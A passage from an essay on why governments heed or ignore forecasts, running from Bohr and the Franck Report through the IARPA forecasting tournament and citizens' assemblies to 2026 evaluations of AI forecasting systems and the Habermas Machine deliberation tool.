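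Some soldiers had reached similar conclusions. In 1890 Helmuth von Moltke, the retired chief of the German general staff, told parliament that the next European war might last seven years or even thirty. This prospect led his successors to plan a quick victory by attacking first, because they believed Germany could not sustain a long war. Bloch wanted states to settle disputes by arbitration, which no government could do alone. The Hague conference of 1899 set up a court for this purpose but did not require states to use it.

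### Bohr's meetings with Churchill and Roosevelt

The physicist Niels Bohr was not always a good forecaster. In November 1918 he wrote that everyone in Copenhagen was convinced Europe could never have another war on the scale of the First World War. In early 1943 he turned down an invitation to do war work in Britain because he did not think anyone could build an atomic bomb in time to affect the war. He changed his mind that autumn, after he escaped from occupied Denmark and British officials told him about the Manhattan Project.

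Bohr foresaw more than most people who had worked on the bomb for years. He expected the alliance with the Soviet Union to break down after the war and a secret arms race to follow, with weapons far more powerful than the first ones. In a July 1944 memorandum, later published in *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950), he warned that any temporary advantage "may be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security". He wanted the American and British leaders to tell Stalin about the bomb before using it and to begin talks on controlling it.

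Bohr met Churchill on 16 May 1944, three weeks before the Normandy landings. Aaserud calls the meeting a disaster in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*. Churchill spent much of it talking to his science adviser, and Bohr, who was famous for mumbling, hardly got to explain himself. Roosevelt was friendly when he met Bohr on 26 August and promised to raise the matter with Churchill. But in September, in the *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (1944), Roosevelt and Churchill rejected a suggestion "that the world should be informed" and ordered enquiries to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

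J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that built the bomb, thought Roosevelt and Churchill had misunderstood Bohr's proposal. In lectures abridged in The New York Review of Books, he pointed out that Bohr had wanted a private approach to Stalin, not a public announcement. Churchill also distrusted Bohr because the Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza had invited him to Moscow, although the British secret service had helped Bohr write his refusal. In *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, recorded that he and General Groves saw little danger of an indiscretion. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of the decision, and the Secretary of War had to ask the British for one, according to the State Department.

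It's not clear that Bohr's plan would have worked. He was confident that the Soviet government would respond to an honest offer, and that the huge plants needed to produce bomb material would make controls easy to enforce. Oppenheimer noted that Bohr also expected bombs to become easier to build than they did. Soviet spies had already told Stalin about the bomb project, so an early approach would have given away little. But the failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that Stalin would have refused controls anyway.

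### The Franck Report

On 11 June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, finished a secret report on what the bomb would mean after the war. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) advised against a surprise attack on Japan. The scientists proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that if the United States used it without warning, other countries would not trust American proposals to ban it.

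They were right that secrecy could not protect the American lead for more than a few years and that the United States could not corner the world's uranium. They thought rivals might need three or four years to overcome its head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. Their other forecasts were less accurate:

- They expected other countries to draw level within eight to ten years, but the American arsenal was still many times larger than the Soviet one in the late 1950s.
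- They feared that an enemy would hide bombs in American cities and set them off together, and they saw no protection except to scatter the country's industry and population. They gave little weight to the threat of retaliation, on which both sides came to rely.
- They doubted that the American public would support using the bomb on civilians. In a Gallup poll that August, 85% approved of its use on Japanese cities.

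Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, where an aide falsely told him that Secretary of War Henry Stimson was out of town. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) finds it uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago work, had added a cover note objecting that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb might save, and that unless the bomb was used, the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring.

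The argument did get a limited hearing. On 1 June, before Franck's group wrote its report, Stimson's Interim Committee, which advised on atomic policy, had already recommended an attack without warning. It then asked the Scientific Panel, four physicists including Oppenheimer and Compton, to consider the alternatives. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), the panel reported that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. The committee confirmed its decision on 21 June, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information. Arms Control Wonk (2011) concludes that Stimson and his advisers found the Franck report's recommendations unpersuasive.

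The two groups of scientists largely agreed about the long-term danger, and the panel also wanted the government to talk to its allies before using the bomb. The groups disagreed about how to weigh a future arms race against a war that was killing thousands of people every week. Neither could know whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender.

### Warnings that proved false

Historians remember Bloch and Bohr because much of what they feared came true. Officials at the time also heard alarming forecasts that turned out to be wrong, and they acted on some of them. The Manhattan Project began with one. Franck and colleagues wrote that American scientists had pressed for the bomb mainly because they feared that Germany would build it first, but Germany never came close. Governments followed the scientists' advice promptly and at great expense, and created the danger that Bohr and Franck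 then warned about.

British planners estimated in 1937 that bombing could kill 600,000 people in the first sixty days of a war with Germany, about ten times as many as bombing killed in Britain during the whole of the Second World War. Fear of such bombing added to the case for giving in to Hitler at Munich the next year. In 1976 American health officials feared that a swine flu found at an army base would become a pandemic like the one in 1918. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came, and about 450 of those vaccinated developed a rare paralysing illness.

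Officials therefore have reason to be sceptical. Suppose that 5 out of 100 alarming warnings are true, and that an adviser endorses four of those five but also 19 of the other 95. Only four of the 23 endorsed warnings, or 17%, would then be true. To do better, officials would need to know whose forecasts had been right in the past. Nobody kept a record of past forecasts for Bohr or for Churchill's advisers.

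### The IARPA tournament

The American intelligence agencies tried to create them. In 2011 their research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), began a four-year competition called Aggregative Contingent Estimation. Five research teams recruited volunteers and combined their forecasts. The agencies chose the questions, which were the same for all five teams and covered subjects such as oil prices, changes of leader and clashes in the East China Sea. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* reports 500 questions and more than a million forecasts.

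IARPA ranked the teams by the Brier score, which measures how far a forecast was from what happened. For each possible outcome, the scorer takes the probability the forecaster gave, subtracts 1 if the outcome occurred or 0 if it did not, and squares the result. The score is the sum of these squares, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the example of someone who says that an event is 90% likely:

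- If it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02.
- If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62.

Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. The rule also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.42 by reporting 70%, but a worse 0.50 by exaggerating to 90%.

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania, won the tournament. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report that the project's best method beat the simple average of an untrained control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. IARPA stopped funding the other university groups after the second year, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*.

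During the tournament, Good Judgment also randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Team members exchanged news and criticised each other's reasoning on a website. After the first year, the researchers put the 60 best volunteers, about the top 2%, into five teams and called them superforecasters. The table gives average Brier scores in the second year for questions that stayed open at least a month.

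| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first week a question was open, the superforecasters were about as accurate as untrained people working alone were in its last week. Their scores did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if the first year's results had been luck.

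Tetlock and colleagues estimate that training forecasters, putting them in teams, and recruiting and keeping better ones each improved accuracy by roughly 10%. Better statistical methods of combining the forecasts improved it by about 35% compared with a plain average. These percentages have different baselines, so they can't be added together. The statistical methods gave more weight to people with good records and then moved the combined forecast towards 0 or 1. If several people each say 70% for different reasons, their combined evidence probably justifies a higher figure. One common formula turns an average p into pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ). With a = 2, it raises 70% to about 84%.

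The tournament showed that people can measure and improve judgment about world politics, at least on well-defined questions. In the first two years, the questions stayed open for an average of 102 days. Bloch and Bohr forecast conditions years ahead, so no tournament of this length could have scored their forecasts.

### Why the agencies barely used the forecasts

From 2010 the agencies also ran a prediction market on their classified network, in which staff traded points on future events. A price of 0.6 for a contract that pays one point if an event happens implies a 60% chance. About 4,300 people made roughly 190,000 forecasts. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports an insider's estimate that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the market. None of the paper's interviewees knew of any attempt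 to use the tournament's methods in a finished report, although the agencies did circulate Good Judgment's training. Funding for the market ended in 2020.

It's less certain that the market beat ordinary analysis. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, posted 99 forecasts from 41 reports on the market as questions. The reports used words rather than numbers, so experienced analysts had to estimate the probability each passage implied. The market was more accurate than those estimates. But *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (2019) objects that traders had volunteered and got regular feedback, while analysts often write in a hurry and have no chance to update their forecasts. Traders may also have been unusually good forecasters. Part of the market's advantage may therefore have come from its traders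 and their working conditions.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the programmes. Sixty per cent of them gave answers that pointed to bureaucratic politics, 56% to a lack of interest among decision-makers, and 48% to ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8% mentioned difficulty of use, and 8% a lack of transparency.

The first bureaucratic problem was that the market had no permanent owner. IARPA develops methods but does not run permanent services. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole government, took over the market and then handed it back. One analyst had assumed that it was for "people who were bored" and had no real job. Analysts had little to gain from citing the market, and they risked being on record as wrong because its forecasts were numerical. The market also gave a junior analyst's opinion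 the same weight as a senior one's.

Decision-makers had better reasons for their lack of interest. One interviewee said that most big foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Another thought that the designers had neglected the questions that mattered for policy in favor of ones they could score. A minister also cannot learn from a bare probability why something is likely or how to change it.

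These opinions about causes come mostly from people with links to forecasting projects, who may underrate the case against the tools. Many thought a senior official who demanded the forecasts would solve most of the problem. Sixty per cent wanted to require analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them, while others feared this would become a formality. In late 2024 the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* was still proposing that the intelligence agencies adopt crowd forecasting.

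### Citizens' assemblies in Ireland and France

Governments also ask the public for advice. In a citizens' assembly, people chosen largely at random hear from experts and campaigners, discuss a question and vote on recommendations. Ireland and France each held a well-known assembly and treated the results very differently.

The Irish assembly had 99 citizens and a judge as chair. It spent five weekends in 2016 and 2017 on the Eighth Amendment, the part of the constitution that banned almost all abortions. The members voted to replace it with a clause that let parliament decide, and 64% said abortion should be legal for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee took up the main proposals, and 66.4% of voters approved the constitutional change in May 2018. Parliament passed the new abortion law that December.

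The French convention began in October 2019, after the "yellow vest" protests against a fuel tax. Its 150 citizens had to find fair ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40% below 1990 levels by 2030. President Emmanuel Macron promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the ministries. In June 2020 they gave him 149 proposals, and he immediately rejected three, including a tax on dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways.

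| | Ireland, abortion | France, climate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | A new constitutional clause, 13 legal grounds for abortion, and 5 proposals on health care and education | 149 proposals |
| Enacted | The clause in full. The law covers all 13 grounds in the first 12 weeks, but after that only grave risks to the woman and fatal conditions of the foetus | About 15 unchanged, and more than a third in weaker form, by the news site Reporterre's count in March 2021 |

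The French government claimed a much higher number because it counted measures it had adopted only in part. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights on routes that a train could cover in less than four hours. The law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours, which affected only a few routes. The convention's members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals.

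The Irish assembly had an easier task in some ways. It worked mainly on one question, and the constitution required a referendum whatever politicians preferred. Many politicians also wanted help with a subject they had avoided for years. The French proposals affected airlines, carmakers, farmers and landlords, who had not taken part and could lobby ministries and parliament afterwards. Irish governments have not followed all of their assembly's advice either, and none has introduced the fixed parliamentary terms it recommended.

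### Government use of AI since 2025

AI could remove one obstacle identified in the interviews. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that decision-makers need to explore many choices, and that assembling human forecasters for each is slow and expensive. AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people on some tests and can answer follow-up questions in minutes. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks using the forecasts may now be the harder problem.

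The clearest government use of AI forecasting so far is for weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which many governments fund jointly, has run an AI model alongside its older one since February 2025. That summer, India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers. Farmers already wanted these forecasts because they have to decide when to sow, and anyone could soon check whether the forecasts were right. Governments have disclosed much less about using AI to forecast politics or war, though intelligence agencies might not announce such use.

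Some governments also use AI to read what the public tells them. In 2025 the British government tried a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The tool found nearly the same themes as officials who read the responses. In Kentucky, almost 8,000 residents of the Bowling Green area voted online on ideas for the next 25 years, and an AI system summarised where they agreed. Such tools make it cheaper to consult more people, but they would not have helped the French convention, because everyone could already read its 149 proposals.

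Easy access to AI forecasts might even make institutions less likely to use them. In *AI can forecast the future* (2026), Harford argues that officials learn from working through a forecast together, and that they lose this if they just get a number from a machine. He cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes that found that taking part in forecasting tournaments reduced political polarisation.

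### Which part of judgment failed

Of the four parts of judgment, foresight was rarely the only one missing.

| Case | Main failure | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Bloch | Agreement, and partly foresight | Armies overrated the attack, but no state could safely disarm or accept arbitration alone |
| Bohr | Agreement | The two leaders refused to open talks with Stalin, partly because they misread the proposal |
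| Franck Report | Agreement | Advisers put ending the war ahead of preventing an arms race |
| Fear of a German bomb | Foresight | Governments acted quickly on a mistaken forecast |
| Forecasting tournament and market | Commitment and execution | No office had a lasting duty or budget to put the forecasts to use |
| Irish assembly | Execution, in part | As late as 2023, only 11 of 19 maternity hospitals offered full abortion services |
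| French convention | Commitment | Nothing bound the president or parliament to his promise |

These cases cannot show how often foresight fails, because people remember warnings that came true and forget dangers that nobody saw. Bohr's case could also count partly as a failure of foresight, because Roosevelt and Churchill might have listened to him if they had believed that the Soviet Union would have a bomb by 1949. General Groves and others expected it to take much longer. A trusted record of whose forecasts had been right might have helped Bohr more than a better forecast.

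## What AI forecasting can and cannot do

AI systems can build such a record quickly, since one system can answer hundreds of questions in a few months. Most AI forecasters consist of a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and a program that guides it through the research. Start-ups such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen sell specialised versions. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that ordinary models are about six months behind these specialised systems.

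### From question to probability

In early 2026 Metaculus, a forecasting website, asked bots whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before 15 March. A typical bot starts by giving an AI model the question, the date and the exact conditions for a "yes". The model splits the problem into smaller questions, such as whether the company has hired banks and how long other companies took to file after doing so. It writes search queries for each one, and the bot discards results that are old or irrelevant.

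The model then looks for a base rate (how often similar events have happened) and adjusts it for the news. Metaculus has its own bots write down four things before answering: the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one way the event could fail to happen and one way it could happen. It also tells them that "the world changes slowly most of the time".

A single run can go wrong, so developers usually combine several. Taking the median limits the effect of one odd run. If five runs give 12%, 15%, 18%, 20% and 45%, the median is 18%, while the average is 22%. The best open-source bot in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament took the median of several companies' models.

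The last step is calibration. A calibrated forecaster's 80% predictions come true 80% of the time. If a system's 80% predictions come true only 70% of the time, its developer can lower later forecasts to match. Some developers also cap forecasts at limits such as 2% and 98%, because a confident mistake greatly worsens the score under many scoring rules. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which brings together Metaculus's analyses, discusses the value of calibration, capping, search and aggregation.

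The software built around a language model seems to matter more than it used to. Metaculus enters bots in forecasting tournaments that all use the same simple prompt with different models. At least one of these bots reached the top ten in each of the five earlier tournaments, but none of the 65 did in spring 2026. For purely numerical series, though, the language model may add nothing. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing the language model from several systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it.

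### Accuracy so far

The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters. Its questions come from databases of prices, conflicts and economic statistics, and from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In late 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Scores here run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and always answering 50% gets 0.25.) The institute projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026.

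Parity seems to have come a little sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably reached parity, meaning that their scores were too close to those of skilled humans for the difference to be statistically significant. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would put it at least this far behind 41% of the time. The evidence for parity is weaker for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, whose p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the median superforecaster.

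Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* compares this to a race against people who left the track two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the comparison, but the institute also concedes that its estimate becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

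Another problem with the market questions is that forecasters can see the current market price and copy it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 forecasters in the test had scored worse than that price by August. No one, including the superforecasters, had demonstrably beaten it once the number of entrants was taken into account. A high rank on these questions may therefore partly reflect an ability to copy a good price without adjusting it.

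Metaculus avoids both problems in its FutureEval tournaments. Ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots in the same months, and the bots cannot see their answers. Metaculus chooses the ten best bots by their results on other questions, takes the team's median on yes-or-no questions, and compares it with the professionals' median. On such a question the head-to-head score is

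100 × ln(b / h),

where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. Zero means equal accuracy. If the humans said 70% and the bots 57%, the bots score about −20.

The table gives the average scores. The ranges up to spring 2026 come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the latest score comes from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

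| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.5 to 6, as implied by p = 0.935 |

A score of −0.26 is like forecasting 69.8% when the professionals forecast 70%. The range is still wide enough that either side could have a modest advantage. Individual professionals remain hard to beat. Nine of the ten outscored every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Luck affects individual rankings more than team scores, but if an institution could consult only one forecaster, the best choice on this record would still be a person.

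In the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete against each other, Preseen's system came third in spring 2026. According to de Neufville, a bot was leading the summer contest on 20 August, and AI systems held five of the top ten places.

These results are good evidence that AI matches skilled people on clear questions with answers a few months away. Governing a dangerous technology also depends on answering kinds of questions that tournaments rarely include.

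### Conditional forecasts and the effects of a policy

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens or a government adopts a policy. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts.

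Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone choosing a policy. Suppose a government sends emergency inspectors to laboratories mostly when there are signs of trouble:

| | Share of years | Chance of inspections | Chance of an accident without inspections | Chance of an accident with inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of trouble | 20% | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| No signs | 80% | 10% | 2% | 1% |

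Inspections halve the risk of an accident in both dangerous and safer years. But the chance of an accident is 7% in years with inspections and about 3% in years without them, because inspections are more common in dangerous years. A minister who compared the two conditional forecasts would wrongly conclude that inspections cause accidents.

The remedy is to compare years that were alike before the inspectors arrived. Alexander suggests that AI systems could do this by forecasting every combination of the relevant conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team to forecast. The method works only if the conditions include everything that affects both the policy and the outcome. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works.

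Causal forecasts are hard to test because a government either adopts a policy or does not, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) tried to test them using five policy changes at a fact-checking service on the Chinese social network Weibo. The researchers used data from before each change to estimate what would have happened without it, then put 40 questions to language models and 12 people. The answer key was therefore a set of estimates.

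Games offer a way round this. In Freeciv, a free strategy game, civilisations expand, trade and fight over hundreds of turns. Researchers can save a game, replay it many times with different random numbers and count how often an event happens. They can also change one thing in the saved game and see what difference it makes.

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused eight games at turn 60 and played 1,000 continuations of each. They gave 24 language models a report on each game, asked for forecasts, then revealed one true fact about the later turns and asked again. When the fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change so badly that the fact did not improve their accuracy on average. None did as well as a simple forecast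 based on how often the same event happened in other games. Lee and colleagues set most of the models to reason as little as possible, so the best forecasting systems would probably do better.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, let eleven models reason and asked them about causes directly. They edited saved games, for instance by changing a civilisation's treasury or its attitude to a rival, and compared the results with unedited copies. They scored the predicted effects as

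C = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the real effects).

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always predicts no effect scores 0. If an edit raises income by 10 and a model predicts a rise of 25, it scores −0.5 despite getting the direction right. Most models got the direction right more often than chance, but all eleven scored below zero in the main test. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08. The models also changed their forecasts about as much after placebo edits, which had little or no effect, as after real ones, so they were overreacting to being told that something had changed.

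Knowing how the game worked helped a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 by itself but +0.13 with extra tools and a manual of the game's rules and of patterns from 447 other games. In a simulated epidemic by Lee and colleagues, models also did better when the mechanism was familiar. When told that part of the population would be vaccinated, all 23 models that answered every question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. Without the vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat standard textbook epidemic equations. Ministers dealing with a new technology seldom have a manual or reliable equations.

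Li and colleagues also tested whether better forecasters give better advice. In 36 games, an AI player received suggestions from several models. Kimi K3 forecast trends better than GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, but the player did worse with Kimi K3's advice than when it only reviewed its own plan. It did better than that baseline with advice from the other two models, which had been better at inferring hidden facts and the direction of effects. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to choose a policy adviser by its rank in an ordinary forecasting tournament.

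### Long horizons and rare catastrophes

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2040, but old data can show how models handle trends that eventually break. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave models unlabelled figures for Covid cases, American house prices before the 2008 crash, and prices during hyperinflations. Over long horizons, the more capable models forecast worse. They recognised accelerating growth and extended it well past the point where it stopped. But when growth was steady before the same kind of crash, they did better than weaker models.

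Background knowledge only sometimes solved the problem. More capable models forecast Covid better when given the country and starting date, but naming the setting did not help with hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6's forecast of late-1980s Brazilian prices mentioned that a currency reform might end the inflation, but it still followed the trend, and its central estimates were about seven million times too high.

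In later experiments with Freeciv, Lee and colleagues found nearly the opposite. More capable models tended to do better at every horizon, and models generally underestimated growth. For forecasts 150 turns ahead, models gave figures that they judged had a 25% chance of being exceeded, but outcomes exceeded them 56% of the time. The two sets of results suggest that models are poor at judging when fast growth will end and can err in either direction. Merrill and colleagues add that yes-or-no questions can hide such errors, because a forecast that is wrong by a factor of a million may count as only one wrong answer.

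Rare disasters are a separate problem because AI models can overestimate their probability. Lee and colleagues used Micropolis, a city-building game with fires, floods and plane crashes, to find 940 events whose true probabilities were above zero but no more than 5%. The true probabilities averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Every model would have done better by answering 5% each time. In Freeciv, rare events had an average chance of 2%, and the models put it between 13% and 34%. In Micropolis, the more capable models overestimated less, and wording also affected the size of the error.

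Part of the problem may be that the models allowed for uncertainty, since they saw only a written summary of each game. But an official deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster needs to know whether the risk is 1% or 10%. Because such disasters are rare, real events correct these forecasts slowly, just as decades without nuclear war reveal little about its yearly risk.

### Forecasting AI itself

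People trying to govern AI need to know how fast it will improve, but forecasters have a poor record on this. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own, with what happened.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
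| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

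Todd was more optimistic about progress than most of the people he compared himself with, so many of them missed the first two results by more than he did. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI researchers did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The scenario *AI 2027*, which many readers thought extreme, was also fairly close. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, put actual progress at about 65% of the pace it described, and later at about 75%. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or national output by now.

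AI forecasters seem to have made the same error. Alexander reports that in early summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. Metaculus builds the expectation of slow change into its prompt. That expectation earns good scores on most subjects but could mislead forecasters in a field that is speeding up.

Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how quickly low test scores can rise. On a steady trend, going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

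Some experts deny that forecasters have a special problem with AI. They point out that the misses in the table are not independent, since all of them followed from the same acceleration, and that bold forecasters would have been badly wrong if progress had stalled. This is a fair objection to ranking people on one 18-month period, but an agency that relied on the usual experts would still have prepared too late.

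### Forecasts that change events, and shared errors

A forecast can also change the event it describes. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described how a rumour that a sound bank will fail can make it fail, because depositors rush to withdraw their money. A forecast that a rival is about to build a powerful weapon could start an arms race in much the same way.

A warning can make itself wrong by prompting people to act. Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance of happening, and a government will cut the chance to 5% if it sees a published forecast above 20%. Any forecast above 20% then lowers the true chance to 5%, and any other forecast leaves it at 40%, so no single published number can be right. The forecaster could publish both numbers, 40% without action and 5% with it, but these are causal forecasts, which models handle badly. A forecaster whose warnings people heed will also seem to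 have a poor record unless the scoring accounts for the response.

Such effects would be stronger if many institutions consulted similar AI systems and acted on the same forecast at once. They would also share its mistakes. Suppose n advisers are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is r. Averaging their forecasts then reduces random error only as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

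independent advisers would. With ten advisers and a correlation of 0.6, this comes to about 1.6. Ten ministries that agreed with one another would have little more evidence than one, like the command posts that all received false data from the same NORAD computer in 1979. The usual practice of pushing a combined forecast towards 0 or 1, which assumes that people have partly different evidence, would then make them overconfident.

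Nobody has measured how similar AI forecasters' errors are in real policy work. The nearest evidence is from Lee and colleagues, who found that all 24 models they tested, from different companies, exaggerated the chance of rare events. Large teams of bots also do poorly. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals in summer 2026, although weak bots explain much of that. Some developers deliberately include a model that makes different mistakes from the others. Institutions could do the same, and have people make their own forecasts before seeing the AI's.

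### What speed and low cost add

AI forecasts would be useful to a government even if they were no more accurate than human ones. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) tried FutureSearch's system on a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. The system produced a long-range forecast in five minutes for $8, drawing on 212 sources.

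At that price, forecasts for all 1,024 combinations of ten conditions would cost about $8,200. An official could compare several versions of a policy before a meeting, find out which assumption matters most, and ask human experts to focus on it. A system could also repeat a forecast every morning and alert staff when the probability jumped. A good forecast produced in five minutes could inform a decision due the same afternoon.

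Low cost also makes it easier to check the forecasters. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which lists probabilities and written reasoning from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside those of experts and a forecasting community. Readers can follow which questions have since been resolved. A ministry could keep a similar record on its own subjects, but developers replace their models every few months, so part of any long record will cover systems that are no longer used.

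## AI tools for deliberation, negotiation and inspection

Better forecasts do not settle disputes over what people want, so researchers have also built AI tools that help a group write a statement its members can accept, tools that bargain on people's behalf, and tools that check whether someone is keeping a promise.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities built the Habermas Machine to find common ground on political questions. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Participants write to the system in private and never talk to one another, as when a mediator meets each side separately. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, used these steps, which took about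 15 minutes per question:

1. Each person writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes many candidate group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on that person's opinion.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings by a voting rule, the Schulze method, and shows the group the leading candidates.
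5. The participants rank these statements themselves. The same rule picks a winner, and each person writes a critique of it.
6. The system writes new candidates that take account of the critiques, selects among them in the same way, and has the participants rank them.
7. Each person chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

The Schulze method compares statements two at a time. Suppose statement A would lower the voting age to 16 for all elections, B would lower it for local elections first, and C would keep it at 18. Three people rank them as follows:

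| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | C | B | A |
| Cara | B | C | A |

Counting only first choices gives a three-way tie. But Ben and Cara prefer B to A, and Ana and Cara prefer B to C, so B beats each of the others by two votes to one and wins.

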